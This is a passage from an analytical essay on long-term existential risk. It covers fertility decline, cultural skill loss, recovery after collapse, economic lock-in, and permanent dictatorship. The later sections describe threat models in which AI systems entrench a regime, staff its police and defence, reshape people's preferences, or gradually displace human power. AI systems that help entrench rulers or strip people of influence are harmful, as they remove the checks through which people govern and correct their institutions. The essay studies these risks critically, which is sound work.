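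Longer-range forecasts rely on statistical models. Geruso and Spears cite one by Raftery and Ševčíková, which gives a 90 percent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. The United Nations has projected that population will peak in the 2080s. If knowledge were growing by 1 percent a year at that point and Jones's other figures held, the boundary would come in the 2320s. The forecast covers most of the time before then and implies roughly a one in ten chance that fertility returns to replacement in that period.

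Population may peak earlier than that. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) notes that the United Nations has substantially lowered its projections, and that many countries already below replacement a decade ago have fallen further. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023. Roger Pielke reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* that Fernández-Villaverde also sees little sense in the rebound that projections assume for countries such as South Korea. If population fell faster, by 1 percent a year, and the boundary stayed where it is, a society would reach it in about 170 years instead of 240.

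### Groups that keep having large families

Some groups still have many children. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If children of large families tend to have large families themselves, such groups should eventually make up most of the population, and the decline should end without any policy to raise birth rates.

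Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that this doesn't follow from inheritance alone. The group's fertility must stay above replacement, and enough of its children must remain in it. A group whose women have six children each can grow even if only 35 percent of them stay. At 2.5 children each, 82 percent have to stay. Geruso and Spears point out that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, including all sixteen groups they examined in India, defined by education, region and religion. They also cite an estimate that, where fertility is below three, differences between families raise the average by only about 4 percent, which would bring a rate of 1.66 to about 1.73.

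These replies show that selection is slow and may fail, but not that it will fail forever. In simulations by Warren, a small group with consistently high fertility needed about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is long after Jones's boundary, but such a group could still end the decline. The planner's trap depends on how much people value descendants, and a population descended mostly from people who wanted large families would value them more and grow again whatever the level of x. So selection is a stronger objection to the claim that the decline is permanent than to the claim that it will be long.

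People might not survive that long. After seven centuries of decline at 0.5 percent a year, 10 billion people become about 300 million. At 1 percent a year, they become about 9 million, who might be too few to protect themselves. Geruso and Spears give the example of an asteroid that costs the same to deflect however many people it threatens. At the same average income, a tax of 0.1 percent on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a tax of 50 percent on 10 million. The chance of extinction per century could therefore rise while selection is slowly raising the chance of recovery.

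### Whether fewer people must mean fewer ideas

Economists who look at the coming decades are less worried than Jones's result might suggest. Weil (2026) estimates in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* that the effect is probably negative but small, and arrives only after a long adjustment. *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, associates lower birth rates with higher output per worker decades later.

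Neither finding contradicts the model, in which income doubles before the boundary, but both suggest why a society might keep waiting. Weil also finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades, since children need support long before they work. Each generation would have to accept a loss for the sake of later ones.

A deeper objection is that better education could make up for a smaller population. Genetic Literacy Project's *The most developed countries have declining birth rates, endangering their economies* (2026) summarises one such argument, that education and population structure matter far more to an economy than population size. Jones answers that education raises the level of skill but does not keep raising it. If every generation starts from nothing and spends sixteen years in school, each reaches about the same high level,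 while the number of people keeps falling. More schooling could postpone stagnation, perhaps for a long time in countries where few people now become researchers, but preventing it would require skill per person to rise forever.

The assumption most likely to fail is that only people produce ideas. Jones says that automation and artificial intelligence might keep living standards growing while population declines. In the equation for knowledge, this would add machine researchers to N. Even if their number stayed constant, knowledge would have no ceiling. Geruso and Spears accept that this is possible but doubt that anyone should be confident it will happen within 300 years, before the number of scientists has dwindled, and warn that "depopulation could win the race". However, two centuries or more is a long time for the assumption to hold, and machine researchers would only need to arrive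 before the decline had badly damaged research.

If machines came to produce nearly all new ideas, the population might still keep falling. An extra child would add almost nothing to knowledge, so the planner would lose one of its two reasons to want a larger population. Income could then grow forever while the population shrank toward zero. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the machines count as humanity's successors and whether their existence has value of its own, which no growth model can settle.

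## Lost knowledge, spent resources and the chance of rebuilding

In Jones's model of a shrinking population, nobody forgets an idea, but real societies do forget how to do things. They also burn fuel that their descendants then cannot use, and some ruin the land that feeds them. These losses make it harder to recover from a decline, but only some could make the decline permanent.

### How a small population can lose its skills

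Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and their whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including fishing nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains the difference by the way people learn. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most fall short, but a few do better than the original through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. In each generation, the average skill changes by

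Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- z is the average level of skill.
- α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original.
- β is how widely the copies vary.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.

The larger the population, the more likely it is that somebody will match or surpass the best practitioner. Skill therefore improves when N is above a critical size and decays when N is below it. Setting the change to zero gives that size:

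N* = e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on, and the critical size nearly triples each time the ratio rises by one:

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 10 | 12,400 |

Henrich illustrates the model with a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. According to the table, a skill with a difficulty of 8 would then begin to decay, while skills with a difficulty of 7 or less would keep improving.

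The Tasmanian record seems to show this mixture. Stone tools became somewhat finer during the island's isolation, but bone tools became rare. Rocky Cape had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear at around the same time. The islanders were still not fishing when Europeans arrived. A harsh climate doesn't explain this well, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place and had nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn clothes. They also had contact with the mainland to their north.

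Archaeologists have disputed much of this. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only artefact we know the Tasmanians gave up. Tasmanians made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone, which is easier than making the baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters they continued to produce. Many of the other missing tools may never have existed on the island. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, although Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

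Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn as the model assumes. In small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and if they learn from nobody else, population size has no effect on skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that population size still matters if people copy the best practitioner even some of the time. Skills then change more slowly, but the critical size is the same. A separate objection, that a community can make up for losing its experts by practising more, seems harder to answer within the model.

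The evidence from other societies is divided. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and only two of them linked larger populations to more complex tools. Henrich and colleagues object that several of these studies relied on census figures, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares information, which may include many neighbouring groups. An earlier paper by Mark Collard, one of Vaesen's co-authors, did find an effect. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Laboratory results conflict too. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative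 cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which paper plane designs improved over the generations when each participant learned from one predecessor, but not when each learned from two or four, possibly because more examples overloaded people's memory.

So Tasmania is doubtful evidence that the process ever happened, though the model still describes how it could happen. The process also has no hysteresis, because if the number of learners rises back above the critical size, the skill starts to improve again, provided that somebody still practises it. The loss becomes hard to reverse only when it keeps the population small or isolated. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse in a draft written in 2019 and 2020, gives the example of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, where people forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck there for generations. She also describes a "food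 productivity trap", in which people who know little about farming can feed only a small population. That population produces few new ideas, and nobody close to starvation will risk a harvest to test one.

The formula also suggests that, after a global disaster, contact among the survivors would matter more for keeping skills alive than how many of them there were. A catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would lower the term β ln N by 4.6β, whatever the starting population. If the 80 million survivors then split into isolated groups of a thousand, the term would fall by another 11.3β.

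### Whether enough fuel and metal remain

Survivors who kept all their knowledge might still lack the means to use it. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell points out that making metal, glass, concrete and artificial fertiliser takes a great deal of heat, most of which now comes from fossil fuels. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) reports him saying that people have already used up the oil that was easiest to extract. Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel, and Dartnell wonders whether anyone could have tested them without cheap coal, or built an internal combustion engine without learning from steam engines first. The blog post *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints the passage in which he raises these questions.

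An industrial civilization might arise without fossil fuels, "but it would be extremely difficult", according to the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. The video channel A Happier World, summarising the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, says that easily accessible coal is disappearing fast and that 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialise without it.

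Rodriguez thinks there is still enough coal within easy reach to rebuild. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as Great Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could dig there without advanced machinery. The mine is evidence against the claim that the easily mined coal is gone, but survivors on another continent could not use it, and every year of mining leaves less in it.

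Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter, and people can make it wherever trees grow. Brazil still uses it to make iron on an industrial scale. But producing it takes a lot of land. On the rough assumption that a hectare of managed woodland yields about a tonne of charcoal a year, replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken about 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. An emptier world would have plenty of woodland, though cutting the trees and moving the charcoal would take a lot of labour.

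Wind and water can supply power without fuel. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That is slightly more than the energy one average European uses, so a society with windmills alone would be poor by modern standards. Water turbines produce far more. Survivors could take the copper wire and magnets they needed for generators from abandoned machines, as people did during the Bosnian War when they made floating generators from car alternators.

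Metals are less of a problem than fuel, because using a metal does not destroy it. Miners have taken much of the richest ore, but much of that metal is now above ground in a purer form. People could melt down scrap long before they relearned how to smelt ore, and some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years. Scavenged tools could also save time. The first precise metal screw took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to make, but a survivor who found one in a workshop could use it to cut many more. Sulphur would be harder to obtain, because people have emptied most of the accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could also extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, but the chemistry is difficult.

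Fuel is therefore the resource that people could use up. Rodriguez expects that enough remains to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure there would be enough if civilization collapsed repeatedly.

### Overshoot in the HANDY model

A society can also decline because it uses living resources such as soil, forests and fish faster than they renew themselves. The best-known model of this kind is HANDY, short for "human and nature dynamics", which Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published in 2014. It divides people into commoners, who work, and elites, who do not. Both live on a store of wealth that the commoners produce from nature, and each member of the elite may consume many times as much as a commoner. Natural resources change according to

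dy/dt = γy(λ − y) − δxy

Here y is the amount of natural resources, λ is its maximum, γ sets how fast the resources regrow, x is the number of commoners, and δ is how much each commoner extracts.

When nature is plentiful, wealth accumulates and the population grows. The stored wealth lets the population keep growing for some time after nature starts to decline, so it rises well above the number the land can support. Then the wealth runs out and people starve. If people have overused nature only moderately, it recovers and the cycle begins again. If they have overused it more heavily, the paper reports an irreversible collapse, in which people, wealth and nature all fall to zero. This can happen even in a society with no elite. Great inequality can cause a different collapse, in which the elite consumes so much that the workers starve, and nature recovers after the workers are gone.

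When the paper appeared, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, a leading authority on collapse, objected that there is no evidence that elite consumption brought down any ancient society. His criticism applies mainly to the model's collapse through inequality. The model also leaves out much of what people do when resources run short, such as moving, trading, changing crops or passing laws.

The irreversible outcome has another weakness. In the equation, regrowth and extraction are both proportional to y, so nature can shrink to a tiny remnant but never to exactly zero. Once enough workers have died, regrowth exceeds extraction and the remnant starts to grow. The population never reaches exactly zero either, so it too can eventually recover. The collapse is irreversible only if we treat the remnant as zero. That may be reasonable for a fishery with six fish left or a hillside with no soil. But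 then the collapse is permanent because of a threshold outside the equations, and we would need evidence about real fish and soil to locate it.

### Recoveries in the historical record

People have recovered from severe regional collapses, though sometimes slowly. The kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece fell between about 1200 and 1150 BC. Their scribes had kept palace accounts in a script called Linear B, which disappeared with the palaces. Greece then had no writing that we know of for about four centuries, until Greeks adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the eastern Mediterranean. The new script was easier to learn, and Greeks soon used it for things they had never written in Linear B, such as poetry. They had a script to adapt because their neighbours had never stopped writing.

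After the fall of the western Roman Empire, the city of Rome did not regain its peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years later. Other cities had outgrown ancient Rome long before then, so its population is a poor measure of how long Europe took to recover. But some techniques took nearly as long to recover. According to Rodriguez, people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still there to study.

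Written instructions may do little for people who have no use for what they describe. Rodriguez thinks a modern collapse would be different because we have books, but the Romans had books too. The architect Vitruvius described the volcanic ash that lets mortar set under water, and medieval monks kept copying his text. Medieval Europeans probably lacked the demand for huge concrete buildings, along with the organisation and practical experience to build them.

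Populations have recovered from disasters faster than institutions have. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, but Europe's population returned to its earlier level within two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bombing, with help from the rest of Japan.

All these cases were regional, and people elsewhere kept the knowledge, crops and tools that the damaged region lost. A Happier World notes that no catastrophe in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population. There is therefore no historical example of every region collapsing at once, with nobody left to copy from.

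The historical record of collapses is also a biased sample. If an early collapse had permanently ended civilization everywhere, there would be no historians, so historians will always find that civilization as a whole recovered, even if recovery was unlikely. This bias is weaker for regional collapses, because people elsewhere could still observe a region that never recovered. Frequent regional recoveries are therefore real evidence, but about a less severe kind of disaster.

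### Estimates of the chance of rebuilding

Rodriguez has published the most detailed estimate, though she warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. She supposes that survivors have lost both industry and farming, and asks whether their descendants would regain them. Farming seems likely to return, since people invented it independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last glacial period. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once. It might need a rare combination of conditions, or it might have spread from Britain too quickly for anyone else to invent it independently. Some historians think periods of growth in ancient Rome and Song China could have led to industry, but neither did.

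She takes 10,000 years as her best guess for how long it would take a farming society to industrialise without help from the past, and 90,000 years as a pessimistic one. She then estimates how much each legacy of the old civilization would speed this up or slow it down:

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover objects | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
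| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these estimates make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as civilization's original development. Most of the gain comes from her estimate for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the range would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so recovery could take longer than the original development did.

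She next compares the wait with the risk of natural extinction, such as an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption. From how long the genus *Homo* has survived, this risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. The shorter history of *Homo sapiens* alone supports only a weaker limit of 1 in 14,000. The chance of recovering before extinction is then as follows:

| Time needed to recover | Extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year | Extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year |
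|---|---|---|
| 100 to 3,700 years (best guess) | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
| 1,000 to 33,000 years (pessimistic) | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |
| About 10,000 years (no help from the past) | 99% | 58% |
| About 300,000 years (as long as the first time) | 74% | 4.5% |

Her main estimate of 97 to 99.99 percent uses the lower extinction risk. The second column is close to a worst case, because the true natural risk is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000. However, survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might face dangers that their distant ancestors did not.

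A more basic limitation is that her figures match the earlier formula with constant rates, so they don't cover a recovery rate that keeps falling. They show that a long wait is no great obstacle if the survivors' prospects stay the same, but they don't establish how likely that is.

Others reach similar conclusions less formally. According to the channel's summary of his chapter, MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even from losing 99 percent of its people, though it might take centuries. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule it out. These assessments draw on much of the same evidence, and Rodriguez worked under Dartnell's supervision with guidance from MacAskill, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

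### What could prevent recovery

The people who built the first industrial societies had no scrap metal from an earlier one, no books explaining how to do it and no example to copy. Losing these things can therefore slow recovery greatly, perhaps to the pace of the original development, but cannot by itself make it impossible. Books and ruins would eventually disappear, though Rodriguez estimates that books in dry climates could last for centuries, and that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. As the books decay, the recovery rate should fall towards that of people starting afresh rather than to zero.

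A loss could prevent recovery entirely only if it removed something the first builders of civilization had and needed. A stable climate may be one such thing, since farming seems to have begun only after the last glacial period ended, about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote her draft, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels. The warming would eventually end, but her table gives people only a 74 percent chance of surviving a 300,000-year wait, at the lower extinction rate.

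The loss of easily mined coal is the other candidate for a point of no return. Coal takes millions of years to form, so its loss is effectively permanent. The first industrial revolution used coal, but we don't know whether every industrial revolution must. If a society could industrialize more slowly with charcoal and water power, the loss of coal would be another delay. Otherwise, a civilization that had burned its accessible coal could not industrialize again after a collapse, and it would discover this only after collapsing.

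Even a complete material recovery might not restore humanity's potential. Belfield thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the rebuilt world, since they could be much worse than today's. A society that had regained its mines, libraries and power stations could still be unable to change those systems.

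## Political control and growing dependence as sources of lock-in

People can get stuck with a political or economic system that nobody set out to make permanent. One cause is increasing returns, where a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. For example, the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting railways use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In this model, chance events can lock an economy into one technology even if it isn't the best, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to get the economy out.

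### How early advantages build up

A Pólya urn is a simple model of this process. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back along with another ball of the same colour. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely to come up next time. Red's share of the urn eventually settles towards a fixed value. Before the first draw, that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

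The following table shows how red's prospects change if it holds 30 percent of the balls at different stages:

| Balls in the urn | Red balls | Chance of a long-run red majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9% |
| 20 | 6 | 3% |
| 50 | 15 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.002% |

No single draw decides the outcome. With 3 red balls out of 10, one more red ball raises the chance of a red majority from 9 to 17 percent. With 30 out of 100, it raises the chance from 0.002 to 0.004 percent. But as the total grows from 10 to 100 balls, a red comeback goes from plausible to practically impossible. Someone who tracked only red's share would miss this change, because the share is 30 percent in every row.

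We can identify a point of no return for the urn only if we specify how many balls someone can add. Adding 4 red balls to an urn with 3 red and 7 black restores even odds, but it takes 40 to do the same for an urn with 30 red and 70 black. Someone with only 10 spare red balls can restore even odds in the first urn but not in the second. Similarly, an institution can become harder to reform as more laws, careers and habits come to depend on it, even if its popularity never changes.

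### Whether markets really lock in mistakes

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* discusses an example of Arthur's in which the first person to adopt technology A gains 10 and the first to adopt technology B gains only 4. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next. But B improves faster as more people adopt it, and if everyone's gain depends on the final number of adopters, B is better for all once there are more than thirty.

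Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the outcome depends on what people know. If everybody knows the payoffs and expects many adopters, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is bad luck rather than an avoidable mistake. If only a few people know, they can profit by buying the rights to B and subsidising its first users. In a version where firms choose between two towns, a landowner in the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract 100 firms, while a rival in the worse town could spend only 1,450.

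Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute a famous example, the victory of the VHS video format over Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, so Betamax should have won if an early lead were enough. But VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch. They conclude that buyers switched to the format that suited them better.

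This is good evidence against assuming that every early lead lasts. But Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether people made an avoidable mistake, not whether they can still undo it. They accept that people often make reasonable choices that turn out badly and are costly to reverse. A civilization could permanently lose most of its potential through such a choice, even if nobody was to blame.

Their remedy also works better for video recorders than for governments, because a company can own a format and profit from improving it, but nobody can buy a political system, subsidise its first users and collect the gains from later generations. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their negative verdict on the evidence to private markets and added that less is known about other settings.

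### What has ended past regimes

Increasing returns can make an alternative too expensive, but rulers can also forbid it. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long such a ban could last. He argues that past totalitarian regimes were vulnerable mainly to changes of leadership and to the existence of freer countries. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, and the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed the systems they inherited. None of the three rulers was brought down by a popular uprising.

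Dictatorships more generally have ended in at least four ways, and technology might remove each of them:

| Cause | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | China's leaders opened the economy after Mao's death | Much longer lives, or AI systems that keep a ruler's goals after his death |
| Revolt | Romanians overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 after the army changed sides | Mass surveillance and automated police and soldiers |
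| Outside rivals | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany | A world government or an overwhelming military lead |
| Disagreement within | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened the Soviet Communist Party's control | Screening of officials, or AI officials that all have the same goals |

Caplan wrote before modern AI and worried more about life extension, drugs and genetic tests that could identify or prevent dissent, and world government. He argued that rival states, besides posing a military threat, give people somewhere to flee and let both citizens and leaders see that another system works better. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He didn't derive this figure from data, so it is best read as an expression of how seriously he takes the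 danger.

The most detailed argument that a regime could last almost forever comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Their argument has several steps:

1. The founders of an institution build AI systems that understand and share its goals.
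2. They store these systems as digital data, which computers can copy exactly.
3. They keep copies in many places and regularly compare them, so that the majority can correct any copy that has changed.
4. They let these AI systems do the institution's work, including its defence, so that it no longer depends on people who might die, rebel or change their minds.

A constitution alone cannot keep an institution's goals fixed, because later judges may interpret its words differently. An AI institution could instead restart an original copy of the AI and ask it what the founders meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

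A hypothetical example shows how much copying helps. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks, the chance that most are corrupted at once is about 1 in 100,000 with five copies and about 1 in 2 billion with eleven. These odds hold only if the copies fail independently. Extra copies would be useless against a design flaw that they all share, or one attack that reaches them all.

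MacAskill (2025) discusses further mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. People who live indefinitely could keep power indefinitely. Designers of new minds could choose what those minds want, and people might alter themselves so that their values never change. A group with a large enough technological lead might never face a serious challenger. MacAskill also points out that an event can have permanent effects without fixing a single outcome. For example, an event that permanently raised the chance of tyranny from 10 to 40 percent would do lasting damage, although free futures would remain possible.

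### The case for expecting regimes to keep falling

History is the obvious reason to doubt that a regime could hold power permanently. Rulers have always wanted to do this, and no technology has yet made it possible. The Nazi regime, for example, lasted twelve years, though the Nazis spoke of a thousand-year empire.

A regime can be permanent only if it removes every cause of its own downfall. If succession, revolt, outside rivals and internal disagreement each have a 0.5 percent chance of ending a regime in any year, it will last about 50 years on average. If technology removes three of the four, the average rises to only 200 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime must keep the combined risk from all causes to about 1 in 1.4 million a year or less.

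The tools of control could also create new dangers for the ruler. A dictator who replaces his generals with AI systems no longer has to fear the generals, but he has to trust the AI systems and whoever can alter them. His opponents may get powerful AI too. The regime must also survive the years before its control is complete, when its rivals can see what it is building and still have armies that could stop it.

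These arguments make permanence unlikely for any particular regime, but not impossible. Past regimes ruled without these technologies, so their failures are weak evidence about how a regime with all of them would fare. The four risks may also not be independent, because one sufficiently capable and loyal AI system could reduce them all by handling succession, policing, defence and administration.

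A regime can also fall without recovery following. Hereditary monarchs ruled most large states for thousands of years even though dynasties often fell, because one dynasty usually replaced another. If the technology of control outlives the ruler, whoever overthrows him inherits it. To judge whether a tyranny is permanent, we therefore need to estimate how likely each collapse is to lead to something better. If regimes fall every 200 years but only one in a hundred of their successors restores freedom, recovery takes 20,000 years on average.

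### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose power without a dictator taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even slow improvements in AI could cause this, without any AI system seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People partly steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But the systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

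People can buy what they want mainly because employers need their work. Workers have received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, most income would no longer reach workers by default, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on human supervision might lose to competitors that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make it harder to manage without the machines.

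A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such governments with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without giving ordinary citizens much say. A state funded by the profits of AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state.

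Soldiers and police matter even more, because they may stage a coup or refuse orders if the government mistreats the population they come from. Even totalitarian rulers have needed people to staff their security services. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew large enough to threaten it. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted laws, citizens could become unable to understand those laws without AI's help.

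Harmful ideas have so far needed living people to believe and spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create and pass on ideas among themselves, that limit would disappear. AI systems could also change what people want, which would weaken their wish to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich and comfortable but no longer influence where society is going. In the more severe one, they cannot secure even food, land or energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them. In a simple economic model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Even the milder outcome, like a comfortable stagnation, would be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost most of its potential as a result.

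### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop the decline even if they notice it, because each person, company and country has reasons to keep adopting AI. If one country limits AI to protect its citizens' influence, it may fall behind countries that do not, and the most powerful countries could then be those where citizens have the least influence.

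Another objection is that healthy institutions would correct unhealthy ones. A democratic government could tax AI companies, for example, and share the money among its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem. Citizens who once supported the government with their taxes would now depend on it for their income, which would give it new power over them. The arrangement would then work only if the government remained democratic.

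This reply shows that redistribution is risky, but not that it would fail. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state can collect enormous revenue from something other than its citizens' work and still answer to them. Retired people in democracies also have considerable political power, though they do little paid work. Neither comparison is fully reassuring, since working people still staff Norway's government and army, and most workers expect to retire one day. But both suggest that strong institutions can preserve people's influence for a while after their work is no longer needed.

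Another objection is that AI would strengthen people as well as replace them. An AI adviser could explain a complicated law to any citizen, or bargain on behalf of thousands of people who could never have organised themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose such AI delegates, along with better democratic procedures and a requirement that people be able to understand important AI decisions. They think limits on AI would mostly delay the process, because the more valuable an unrestricted system is, the harder people will try to get around the limits. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it, though they believe intervention is still possible.

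Estimates of the danger depend heavily on judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives and historical comparisons, which make the direction of change plausible but give little evidence of its speed. They propose measuring the speed directly, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the role of AI in policing and lawmaking. They do not specify where the critical thresholds lie.

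### Damage that accumulates until a shock

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with a society that runs smoothly without regard for people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes one that ends in collapse. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms over a long period, which might include misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions, malicious use, and economic or political instability. Society could survive any one of these harms, but together they make it less resilient, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superhuman AI system causes a sudden catastrophe.

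On this account, the shock that starts the collapse is only part of the cause. A financial crisis or an epidemic that a healthy society would survive could destroy one whose institutions had already lost people's trust. The point of no return might therefore come before the shock, once it is too late to rebuild enough resilience to withstand it. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

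Kasirzadeh attributes the decisive view to Ord, who writes that an existential catastrophe must be a decisive moment in human history. The two hypotheses may be closer than this suggests, because under Ord's rule for dating a catastrophe, the decisive moment could come at the end of a long accumulation and pass unnoticed. Kasirzadeh thinks the two hypotheses are complementary.

A long list of harms is not enough to support the accumulative hypothesis, because societies also repair damage. Suppose AI causes one serious disruption a year, and each takes ten years to repair. The number of unrepaired disruptions rises to about ten and then stays there. It keeps rising only if disruptions become more frequent or repairs take longer. Damage to courts, newspapers, schools and science could slow repairs, since people rely on these institutions to find and fix other problems. Evidence that repair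 is slowing would therefore support the hypothesis better than a growing list of AI incidents.

Kasirzadeh writes that risk assessment, historical trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring could help to set a critical threshold, but she does not estimate one. Her hypothesis describes how a slow decline could become irreversible, but she leaves open how to judge a society's distance from that point.

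### A proposed reversibility threshold

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, mathematically models a "reversibility threshold" beyond which people can no longer use normal institutional processes to rebuild their lost capacity to govern.

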